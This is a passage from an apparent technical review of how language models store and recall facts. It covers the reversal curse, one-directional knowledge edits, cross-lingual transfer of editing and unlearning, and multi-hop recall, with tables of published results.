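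Jeon and colleagues explain why masked training helps at all. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to predict A from a B on its right, whereas in the reverse question, B is on the left. In a one-layer masked model, the contribution of B to the logit of A is

α · Y(A, B)

where α is the attention that the hidden position pays to B, and Y(A, B) is the evidence that B provides for A. With the position encodings that most current models use, only α depends on where B is. The model can therefore learn Y(A, B) from one word order and use it in the other. The evidence that A provides for B is a different number, Y(B, A), so the two word orders share an entry but the two directions do not.

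To test this, they trained one-layer models on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital. When given the capital first and asked for the lowercase letter, the masked models were right 34% to 56% of the time, depending on sequence length, while a left-to-right model scored 0%. Accuracy also depended on how the model encoded position. In sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% when a token's own contribution varied with its position, 43.1% with RoPE, the most common scheme today, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention by distance.

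### Models that link the two directions

Left-to-right models can sometimes learn a structure that covers both directions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, trained transformers with 206 million parameters on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out who the fathers and mothers were, which a model could work out by reversing the facts about sons and daughters. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but those trained with weak weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, failed on the omitted facts. With stronger weight decay, some models got the omitted facts right almost every time, while others that differed only in their random seed still failed.

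The researchers tested whether a single matrix M for each relation could score pairs of people:

score(s, o) = sᵀ M o

Here s and o are the model's vectors for the two people. Swapping them is the same as transposing the matrix, since sᵀ M o = oᵀ Mᵀ s, so a model with this structure could use the same two vectors to answer both questions. In a model that succeeded at reversal, this test picked the right person more than 95% of the time in the middle layers, compared with a chance level of one third, and the transposed matrix for "husband" worked for "wife". In a model that failed at reversal, accuracy on the same test stayed low in every layer.

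Edits provided the most direct evidence of a link. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the output matrix of one MLP so that the model would name a new husband for a woman, and repeated this for 50 facts per model. Both kinds of model learned the new husband, but only the successful ones also named the woman as his wife and him as the father of her children. Across models, the accuracy of the matrix test explained 94% of the variance in how well edits carried over. Fully separate entries could not produce this result, because the edit trained only one direction.

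It is uncertain whether large language models have such a structure, and Kim and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. Their task is also easier than most, because each prompt contains the family name that the answer shares, so the model only has to choose among the family's ten members. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a left-to-right model on 39,800 three-token sequences, nearly all in forward and reverse pairs, and it still failed.

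Kim and colleagues also cite *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) as suggesting that the problem is retrieval rather than storage, because models that can't produce the reverse answer can sometimes pick it from a list. But this doesn't require a reverse entry, because if the list contains A, the model can recall B from A and check that B matches the question.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that multi-token names are part of the difficulty in reversing facts. They first gave every entity and relation its own single token and trained left-to-right transformers on pairs of inverse facts. For new entities seen in only one direction, the mean reciprocal rank of the reverse answer was between 0.81 and 0.975. This measure is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. But when each entity had a two-token name, like a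 first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0.0%, regardless of network depth.

Wang and Sun attribute this to the binding problem, the question of how a network combines scattered information into one concept. A transformer builds the vector for a name it reads in its lower layers and the vector for a name it predicts in its upper layers, and they suggest that it never learns that both stand for the same person. In addition, people with similar names activate overlapping sets of neurons. Suppose that two people have vectors a and b and neuron activations α and β. If a training step involves both, it changes a by

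Δa = −η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

where η is the step size and L the loss. The second term is an unwanted change that comes from learning about the other person, and it grows with the overlap α · β.

Wang and Sun then trained a model to predict the vector that its lower layers would compute for the answer, instead of the answer's tokens. This made reversal possible, but performance declined in deeper networks and when more entities shared part of a name. Adding a special memory layer that kept similar names apart improved performance considerably. The design requires knowing where the network represents each entity, and the memory layer is designed for entities with only one name. Wang and Sun measured accuracy but did not examine whether their successful models used one entry or two.

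### Edits that work in one direction

ROME and its successors store the new attribute under the subject's key. To find out whether an edited model can also use the new fact from the other end, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built a benchmark called BAKE. One of its edits makes Paris the capital of England. The model should then answer "Paris" instead of "London" when asked for the capital of England, and "yes" when asked whether it is Paris. The table gives success rates for Llama 3 8B:

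| Method | Forward question | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.69% | 0.24% | 34.86% |
| MEMIT | 97.72% | 0.19% | 28.88% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45% | 0.88% | 30.24% |
| IKE | 97.99% | 51.78% | 76.83% |

IKE puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. Most of the other methods did not make the desired reverse answer more probable, and they left the probability of the original answer almost unchanged. For example, after a ROME edit, the model named "Tainted Love" as a song by Hoagy Carmichael, but it still answered Ed Cobb when asked who wrote it.

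The yes-or-no results are probably weaker than they look. BAKE treats the score before editing as zero, but it filtered the edits only by the open question. Guo and colleagues measured this score in two unedited diffusion models and found 30.6% and 18.2%.

ROME's formula predicts the failure on open questions. A prompt about the capital of England doesn't mention Paris, so the edited layer receives the key for England, which overlaps little with the key for Paris. By the same reasoning, the edited model should still answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. BAKE doesn't test this, because its reverse questions are only about the new attribute.

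### Writing an edit from both sides

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues found that edits to diffusion language models do not work in both directions, even though these models can fill in a hidden subject as easily as a hidden attribute. In LLaDA-8B, attention in the first layer mixes the wording of the relation into the vector of whichever entity is visible. The key that reaches the early MLPs therefore depends on the phrasing and direction of the question as well as on the entity.

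Their editor starts from one statement and creates several versions of it. The forward versions hide the attribute, while the reverse versions show the new attribute and hide the subject. Some versions also hide part of the relation, so that the edit depends less on the exact wording. For each direction, the editor finds one value that works for all versions and writes it into an early MLP under the average of their keys. The scores below are for BAKE's open reverse questions:

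| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.35% | 20.26% |
| Forward only | 22.52% | 20.13% |
| Both directions | 42.03% | 72.97% |
| Both directions, with the relation partly hidden in some versions | 63.24% | 83.57% |

The forward-only edit succeeded on 95.5% of forward prompts in LLaDA but had almost no effect on the reverse questions. Guo and colleagues also measured how much of the installed update a question activates, using the key overlap in ROME's formula. For reverse questions in LLaDA, this share was 0.08 after a forward edit and 0.56 after an edit in both directions. Hiding part of the relation raised the share only to 0.61, but improved the answers much more. The improvement remained when the researchers kept the number of versions the same, so it did not come from using more of them.

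These results are good evidence that editing methods write separate entries for the two directions, even in a model that reads text both ways. They are weaker evidence about facts learned in training, because masked training would sometimes have hidden the subject too, and so taught the model the reverse direction. Having two entries doesn't mean the fact is stored redundantly, since neither can be used to recall it in the other direction, but changing the fact completely requires changing both.

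The scores also overstate how often the edited models would generate the new answer because, as in CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the new answer ranks above the original one, even if a third answer ranks above both. In a separate test, the models answered reworded forward questions in their own words. This test included only questions that the unedited models had got wrong. After the full edit, 25.5% of LLaDA's answers and 39.3% of Dream's were at least partly correct.

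## One fact in several languages

A model that places the Colosseum in Italy when asked in English may also do so in German, Hindi or Chinese. On one view, the model stores this fact in a single language-neutral entry. The early layers turn every name for the Colosseum into roughly the same vector, the model looks up the attribute once, and the last layers pick the word for Italy in the language of the prompt. On the opposing view, the weights hold a separate entry for each language or script, and an editing method has to change each one, just as it has to change both "A is B" and "B is A".

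A model that reads both English and German text can learn the same fact twice, so matching answers don't show that the two languages share one stored copy. Verma and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that suggest different answers. Fierro and colleagues, in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, found that the representations of subjects and relations largely transfer between languages, which suggests that at least the early steps of recall are shared. Ifergan and colleagues, in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, found that consistent answers do not necessarily come from shared representations, and that edits carry over better between languages with the same script.

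A more direct test is to change a fact in one language and ask the model about it in another. If the change carries over, the two languages share some step in producing the answer. If it doesn't, the languages may have separate entries for the fact, they may reach a shared entry through different keys, or the model may never have learned the fact in the other language.

### An English edit tested in five languages

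Verma and colleagues edited facts in English and tested the edits on translations of CounterFact. In Llama-3.1-8B, ROME edits succeeded in only 51% of cases in English and MEMIT edits in 5%, so neither is a good basis for comparing languages. AlphaEdit worked much better:

| AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1-8B | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success after an English edit | 97% | 90% | 59% | 54% | 58% |
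| Margin gained from an English edit | 7.86 | 4.63 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Margin gained from an edit in the tested language | 7.86 | 2.08 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 1.19 |

The margin is the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one, so an edit succeeds if the margin ends up positive. A model with no information about the subject in Hindi might score about 50% by chance, without any edit. Success rates of 54% to 59% are therefore compatible with almost no transfer, which the margins also suggest. The edit typically multiplied the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old one's by about 2,600 in English but only by 1.3 in Hindi.

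AlphaEdit was also weak when the edit itself was in Hindi, Urdu or Chinese, so only part of the drop is a failure of transfer. In Hindi, an English edit had about a third of the effect of a Hindi edit. The equivalent figure was about a quarter in Urdu and a seventh in Chinese. In German, an English edit had more than twice the effect of a German one.

Script alone doesn't explain the pattern. Hindi edits made with AlphaEdit raised the margin in Urdu by 0.71, slightly more than Urdu edits did, although the two closely related languages use different scripts. But Hindi edits made with ROME barely affected Urdu.

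The results for the other model, Gemma-3-4B, were very different and too erratic to count as evidence for either side. AlphaEdit's English edits raised the margin by 13.8 in English and by 6 to 13 in the other four languages, which on its own would look like strong evidence for sharing. But Urdu edits raised it by 12.8 in English and only 1.9 in Urdu, and on a second dataset, zsRE, English edits did not raise it in English at all.

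### Where the update gets lost

ROME's formula makes it possible to calculate how much of an English edit reaches a question in another language. Let k₁ be the subject's key in English and k₂ its key in Hindi. Let r₁ = v₁ − Wk₁ be the change that the English edit writes for k₁, and r₂ = v₂ − Wk₂ the change that a Hindi edit would write for k₂. After the English edit, the layer's output for the Hindi key is

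Ŵk₂ = Wk₂ + α r₁, with α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

so the difference between the output a Hindi edit would give and the actual output is

v₂ − Ŵk₂ = r₂ − α r₁

Verma and colleagues split r₂ into a part that points along r₁ and a part at right angles to it, r₂ = γ r₁ + r⊥. The squared gap, relative to the squared length of r₁, is then

(γ − α)² + ‖r⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

Suppose that α is 0.4, γ is 0.6 and the orthogonal part is 0.7 times as long as r₁. The squared gap is 0.2² + 0.7² = 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53. Without the English edit, α would be 0 and the squared gap would be 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85, so the edit removes a bit more than a third of the squared gap. A stronger edit in the same direction could remove the remaining 0.04, but not the 0.49.

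The measured values for ROME at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B leave even less room for transfer. The last two columns apply the formula to the averages and are therefore approximate:

| | α | γ | Orthogonal part | Squared gap, no edit | Squared gap, English edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.470 | 0.913 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.231 | 0.901 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.197 | 0.882 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
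| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.297 | 0.966 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

The orthogonal part accounts for most of the gap in every language. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact reduced it only to between 0.77 and 0.80. The orthogonal part is also hard to predict from the English edit. Given only r₁, the best of three statistical models explained less than 4% of the variance in r₂.

A control experiment on 21 facts suggests that this mismatch does not prove separate storage. Verma and colleagues compared an English edit with edits for other statements of the same fact. The orthogonal part was 0.72 for an English paraphrase, 0.83 for the inverse English statement and for German, and between 0.92 and 1.03 for Urdu, Hindi and Chinese. Most of the mismatch therefore appears without any change of language, probably because many different vectors can make a model give the new answer and gradient descent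 finds a different one for each prompt. The vector r₂ is the update a Hindi edit would make, but other updates might work just as well.

The small values of α are more informative. α stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu, but reached about 0.4 near layer 12 for German. The low values are evidence against the simplest version of the shared store, in which a middle MLP holds one entry under a language-neutral key for the subject. If the English and Hindi keys barely overlap, the matrix needs one term for each, even if both lead to the same value. The languages could still share a later step, such as the attention heads that extract the attribute.

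Verma and colleagues then tried to make the keys more similar by fine-tuning layers 16 to 25 so that translations of a subject's name produced similar activations. This raised α to between 0.52 and 0.86, but the success rate of English ROME edits rose only in Urdu (from 47% to 59%) and Chinese (from 34% to 40%). It stayed at 50% in Hindi and fell from 73% to 61% in German, so different keys cannot be the only obstacle.

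The gap formula does not explain these changes either. For the new averages, it gives a larger gap for Urdu and Chinese, where success rose, and a slightly smaller gap for German, where success fell. Gap size also correlated only weakly across facts (0.11 to 0.22) with how much worse an English edit did than a native one.

### Facts the model never learned in that language

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested how far newly learned facts spread between languages. They used TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, which no model could have seen before. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the English version and tested it on the facts they later tried to remove. It scored 93 out of 100 when asked in English, but only 10 to 15 when asked in Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish. An English edit to such a fact could hardly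 change the Turkish answer, because the model rarely answered correctly in Turkish to begin with.

Pretraining might spread facts more widely than fine-tuning, which is brief. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested this by controlling which Persian text a model was trained on. They continued training a 572-million-parameter model, pretrained on English, on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. For 500 facts, they removed either every Persian sentence that mentioned both the subject and the attribute, or every sentence that mentioned the subject. The model then had to pick the right attribute from five candidates. The four wrong ones were chosen to be plausible, such as a country's largest city when the question asked for its capital.

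When all mentions of the subject were removed from the Persian text, the large majority of facts that the model knew in English did not transfer to Persian. Facts about Iranian subjects, which are rare in English text, transferred at close to chance, though facts about the most frequently mentioned of these subjects transferred somewhat better. Removing only the sentences that contained both the subject and the attribute left some Persian evidence for a fact. So when a multilingual model gives the same right answer in two languages, it has often learned the fact in both.

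This supports the third explanation, but not conclusively. If a subject's Persian name never appeared in the training text, a model may fail to connect it with the English name, even if the model could use the fact in any language. Oji and colleagues therefore trained another model on text that kept the names in neutral sentences. Their models are also small, and larger ones may connect names better.

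Other studies suggest that recall in a second language often fails even though the model has stored the fact. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. For each pair of languages, they measured how often a model answered correctly in both and how well it translated the subjects' names. The two measures had a correlation above 0.7 in every model. This could be because models are better at everything in languages they have read more of, but adding the subject's English name to the prompt also improved recall substantially, especially in models trained mainly on English. Since the rest of the prompt stayed in the other language, the model must have been able to use what it had stored under the English name to answer in that language. This would be expected if the languages share an entry but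 reach it by different keys.

The problem can also arise at the output. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models retrieved the right answer in the middle layers but failed to turn it into the right word in the target language. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer factual questions consistently in 12 languages. Its accuracy on a separate test of free-form recall rose from 47.7% to 57.1% in languages used for training and from 35.8% to 44.0% in ten others. They had removed facts that overlapped with the training data from the test, so the model probably gained better access to facts it already had, though some of the improvement may come from answering in the expected form.

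Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, varied the language of the question and the answer separately. They fine-tuned models on invented facts in one language and measured the probability of the correct answer, averaged per token. It rose by 0.82 when both question and answer were in the training language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both were. The model seems able to reach a fact from many languages but express it in only one. However, the test feeds the model the correct answer word by word, and answers in TOFU, one of the sources of these facts, often repeat the name of the invented author they describe. The model may therefore have received the name in the training language even when the question was in another language.

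### Unlearning in one language

Unlearning methods train or alter a model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. If languages share an entry for a fact, unlearning the fact in English should also weaken it in other languages. The best evidence for this comes from *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026). Lizzo and Heck translated the TOFU unlearning benchmark and tested seven methods, including their own, UNLEARN, which finds the directions in weight space that encode the unwanted facts and projects them out. They scored forgetting with a statistical test and counted p-values above 0.1 as success.

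After UNLEARN removed facts from Aya-23 in English, the model passed the test in English (0.315), Italian (0.263) and Spanish (0.248), but not in Hindi (0.040) or Chinese (0.046). It passed in both Hindi and Chinese when the questions were in Latin script. After unlearning in Hindi, the model failed the test in English, Spanish and Italian.

Lizzo and Heck also separated the directions common to all languages from those specific to one. Removing the common directions made the model forget in every language, while removing one language's own directions affected almost only that language. This suggests a shared core with language-specific additions. But the directions describe a whole set of facts about 20 authors, so the result doesn't show that each fact has a shared entry. The evidence for transfer also comes from only one method. The other six methods failed the test even in English in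 the three multilingual models compared, so their results can't show whether forgetting transfers.

Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, found that when Aya-Expanse 8B unlearned facts in one language, it mostly retained them in others. In one example, the model stopped naming an invented author's prize in English but still named it in French. Forgetting sometimes spread between languages, but unevenly. With one method, unlearning in English reduced the probability of the correct answers in Russian to 38% of its earlier value, while unlearning in Russian reduced it in English to 20%. The researchers had first taught the model the facts in all ten languages, so it may have learned a separate entry for each, and the results are therefore weak evidence about facts learned in only one language.

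Xiang and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching facts in a single language. After Qwen2.5-7B learned them in Turkish, it scored 99 in Turkish but only 11 in English. Unlearning in English still lowered the Turkish score by 55 points. When the model had learned the facts in Chinese, unlearning in English had no effect on the Chinese score. The invented authors' names look much the same in English and Turkish but not in Chinese, so the forgetting may have spread through the name. In that case, the transfer would again depend on keys. Their unlearning method taught the model to answer that it doesn't know, and it mainly changed the later layers, so the transfer may involve a learned refusal rather than the loss of a shared entry.

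Skow and colleagues measured what unlearning in one language leaves behind in 173 other combinations of language and script. In the first three rows of their results, 0% means that the model still knows the facts as well as before, and 100% that it does no better than a model never trained on them:

| | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, original language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
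| Removed, question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removed, question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

These are averages over models that learned and unlearned the facts in one of 27 languages, including English. RMU removes all access to the facts when tested in the original language, but three quarters of the access remains in the language where unlearning works least well. GradDiff leaves less, but a value above 100% means that the right answers became less likely than in a model that had never seen them, which suggests suppression or damage rather than clean deletion.

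Even a change of script can bring back an unlearned fact. In one example, the researchers made the model unlearn an author's genre using questions in romanized Hindi. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for the romanized question, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in the usual Hindi script. The answer was in the usual script both times. Separate entries for Hindi and English cannot explain this, because the language never changed. Either the model has an entry for each spelling, or unlearning blocked one route to a shared entry but not the other.

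Anyone who corrects or deletes a fact only in English should therefore expect the old answer to remain in some other languages, particularly those with a different script. Checking for it requires questions in other languages and scripts, with answers in English as well as in the language of the question. Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in every language did more damage to facts the model was meant to keep, so they developed a way to choose a few languages from which forgetting should spread well. Across three model families, this reduced the model's remaining access to the facts in the other languages by 8% to 27% compared with choosing languages at random. Picking the languages that worked best individually was not a reliable substitute.

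## Facts that follow from other facts

The Colosseum is in Italy, and the capital of Italy is Rome. A model that completes "The capital of the country where the Colosseum stands is" with "Rome" may have recalled these two facts in turn, or its weights may hold the answer as a third fact, learned from text that mentions the Colosseum and Italy's capital together. If the model combines the two facts, editing the first to place the Colosseum in France should change the answer to "Paris", whereas a separately stored answer will remain "Rome".

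This question can't show which is the case, because the Colosseum is also in Rome. A model could ignore the country, name the city it associates most strongly with the building, and still be right. Researchers who test models with two-hop questions, which combine two facts, have to rule out such shortcuts before they can draw conclusions from a correct answer.

### Looking up one fact after another

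The entity that links the two facts, here Italy, is called the bridge entity. To compute the answer in a single pass, the model must retrieve the bridge entity and then use it as the subject of a second lookup, so the second fact has to be available in a later layer than the one that retrieves the bridge. If layer 9 produces "Italy" and only layer 5 links Italy to Rome, the model has both facts but can't combine them.

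Redundant storage would help a model combine two facts, which requires a copy of the first in an earlier layer than a copy of the second. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) note in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, two facts would be in the right order about half the time, and more often if some had several copies. With two copies of each fact in random layers, the order is wrong only if both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first. This happens in one of six possible orderings, so the chance of a usable order rises from 50% to 83%.

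In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the two steps in six LLaMA and Pythia models. They built 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each model, they discarded questions it could answer without the song or without the first relation, for example if it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They then used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal state into an unrelated prompt and has the model describe it. The state at "Imagine" produced the bridge entity, here John Lennon, in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer emerged in later layers, at the end of the prompt. When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5.

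Two-step recall predicts this order, but the song's vector might contain Lennon's name regardless of the question, so finding it there doesn't prove that the model used it. Failures provide further evidence. When LLaMA 3 8B knew both facts but got the two-hop question wrong, the bridge appeared late, first showing up at layer 11.9. All but two of the other models also showed a delay.

Biran and colleagues proposed that the second lookup sometimes starts too late, in layers that lack the fact. To test this, they copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and ran the model from there, giving it a second pass through some of its layers. For 32% to 66% of the questions the model had failed, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This is a best case, because a 32-layer model offers 496 such choices and picking one that works requires knowing the answer.

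Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found a related cause of failure using prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". They compared how Llama-2-7B ranked three candidates on 568 questions about people. The right answer (Leopold) came first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity (Mozart's mother, Maria) in 42.4%, and the answer for the subject itself (Mozart's wife, Constanze) in 5.3%. In the failures, the model drew more heavily on upper-layer states at the word "mother", which already favour "Maria". The few remaining layers raise the score of "Leopold", but they raise that of "Maria" more. Yu and colleagues therefore consider the late-lookup explanation only partly right.

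Llama 3 8B's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% when it was given trainable connections that let layer 6 read states from higher layers. Some of this gain may come from training on the task, but it suggests that the model already stored the facts needed for many of the answers it had missed.

Newer studies support the two-step order for short chains but not for longer ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a handover at layer 5 of a model trained on two-hop questions, after which the probability of the final answer began to rise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable at the end of the prompt from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity was readable at the subject only from layer 5.6. They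 did not see this reversed order on two-hop questions.

A model that looked up facts strictly in sequence could not retrieve the last one first. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many plausible entities at once and that later attention selects among them. Some of this early recall may not require facts about the subject, since asking for a capital already makes capitals more likely answers.

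Longer chains are also harder. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of those with three or four hops, counting only questions for which it could recall each individual fact.

### Computed answers and memorized ones

According to Balesni and colleagues, memorized answers explain much but not all of models' success on two-hop questions about real entities. They cite *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) as evidence. Liu and colleagues cite another study in which models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers removed the first fact. Those answers must have had another source.

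To rule out memorized answers, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn to combine facts. On the remaining 243 pairs, the models could answer when allowed to write out the steps, but otherwise did no better than chance.

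When both facts appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the two-hop questions directly. This may not be two-step recall. Balesni and colleagues point out that such a document trains the model to predict the birthplace directly from Russ, which would create the third entry they wanted to exclude.

Their best evidence for computation comes from questions that require combining a new fact with an old one. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. No text could have contained the answer. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and it answered about 20% of the questions that required both. Even if it could recall the old fact behind every correct answer, it combined the two facts in only about three in ten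 of the cases where it could recall both.

It is unclear why two invented facts are so much harder to combine. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the vector a model builds to output a name differs from the one it needs to look up facts about that name. Wang and Sun proposed a similar mismatch to explain the reversal curse. But models do combine an invented fact with a real one, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

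### What edits do to consequences

The first benchmarks for the consequences of edits appeared in 2023. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, which covers 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows GPT-2 XL's average accuracies on four of the benchmark's six tests. MEND is an editing method that trains a second network to compute the weight changes.

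| What the question tests | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact implied by the edit | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| The edited fact as first hop | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| The edited fact as second hop | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| A fact that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

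One of the other two tests uses another name for the subject, and edited models did well on it. The other checks that the model still gives Prince's existing siblings. The scores include only successful edits and questions the model could answer before the edit. So these edits often failed to change facts they should have changed, and also damaged facts they should have left alone.

In samples of 200 failures after ROME edits, the edited models gave the old answer only 20.5% to 27% of the time, depending on the model. In the other cases they gave a different wrong answer or an evasive one, such as "unknown". This suggests that memorized answers didn't cause most of the failures, since the models would then usually have kept giving the old answer. These figures may understate how often old answers survive, because in two of the six tests the old answer is correct and can't count as a failure.

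Models are more likely to have memorized the consequences of facts about popular subjects, because more text states those consequences. This could explain why, after ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on implied facts was 53.8% for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues instead suggest that an edit to a popular subject affects more facts.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, used chains of two to four facts. In one example, the creator of WALL-E becomes James Watt and the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, moves to Beijing. The model should then say that the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in Beijing. A model passes if it gets any of three phrasings right. These are the results for GPT-J, with up to four edits per chain:

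| | Knows all facts in the chain | Answers directly | Answers after writing out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| MEND | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The drop from 40.5% to 7.4% exaggerates the harm done by editing. Before the edit, the model could draw on memorized answers about the real world, but no text states the new answers. A fairer baseline would be the model's ability to combine unedited facts that never occur together in text.

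The questions were not too hard for GPT-J. Zhong and colleagues also kept the edits in an external memory and had the model break each question into steps and check every step against that memory. With this method, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the questions correctly, nearly as many as before editing.

### Deleting a fact that others imply

A fact deleted from a model's weights can still follow from facts that remain. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), Wu and colleagues argued that unlearning should also prevent such deductions.

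Suppose a model has to forget that Ruth is Leo's maternal grandmother, and that it also holds these facts about the family:

1. Leo's mother is Nora.
2. Nora's mother is Ruth.
3. Sam is Leo's full brother.
4. Sam's mother is Nora.
5. Sam's maternal grandmother is Ruth.

Facts 1 and 2 together imply the deleted fact, as do facts 3 and 5. Removing any one of the five is therefore not enough, and removing most pairs isn't either. Without facts 2 and 3, for example, the remaining facts still imply that Leo and Sam share a mother and therefore a maternal grandmother. The only pairs that work are 1 and 3, whose removal leaves nothing linking Leo to the family, and 2 and 5, whose removal does the same for Ruth. Either way, the model loses two facts besides the one it was meant to forget.

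This kind of redundancy exists because some facts imply others. It would exist even if the network stored each fact only once and could not combine them, because a user could ask for facts 1 and 2 separately and draw the conclusion themselves.

Real relations are often less strict than family ties. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore asked how plausible the remaining facts made the deleted one. They applied five unlearning methods to 200 facts in each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. To find supporting facts, they asked the unlearned model about chains of up to three links between the subject and the attribute, and kept the links that it confirmed with enough confidence. Another language model then rated from 0 to 5 how well one could infer the deleted fact from them. The score for a method is

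effectiveness = average of (rating before − rating after) / rating before

If the rating falls from 5 to 1 when the judge sees only the model's confidence in the deleted fact, effectiveness is 0.8. If related facts raise the lower rating from 1 to 3, effectiveness drops to 0.4.

In most settings, taking related facts into account lowered effectiveness by at least 20%. For example, a method called NegGrad+ scored 0.70 on Qwen when tested directly and 0.53 with related facts. In another setting, it scored 0.96 and 0.90 on Llama, but the model kept its previous answers to only 17.5% of questions about neighbouring facts, so high scores like these may reflect widespread damage more than precise deletion.

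In one of their examples, the remaining facts make the deleted one a reasonable guess but don't imply it. After unlearning, Llama was no longer confident that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still confirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place.

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared editing and unlearning in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They arranged facts in hierarchies from broad concepts to specific instances, changed some of them with the editing method AlphaEdit or the unlearning method ReLearn, and tested related facts with four-option questions. Editing tended to alter related facts unintentionally (over-spreading), while unlearning tended to leave traces of the old fact in related answers (under-spreading). In open-ended tests, they measured over-spreading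 at 35% for editing and 15% for unlearning, and incomplete forgetting at 20% for editing and 35% for unlearning.

Their version of unlearning trains the model to give a replacement fact, so the comparison is between two ways of changing a fact rather than between changing and erasing it. Some of the changes also barely worked. In one test on Llama 3 8B, accuracy after editing reached only 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

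Over-spreading is consistent with the failures in RippleEdits. An edit that shifts the subject's whole vector can change the answers to unrelated questions about the subject without changing the answers to questions that require a second lookup.

### Why a consequence may fail to change

An edited model can get a consequence wrong for several reasons, which the score alone doesn't distinguish. The old answer may be stored as a separate fact, the model may be poor at two-step recall, or the edit may be in layers that the second lookup doesn't use.

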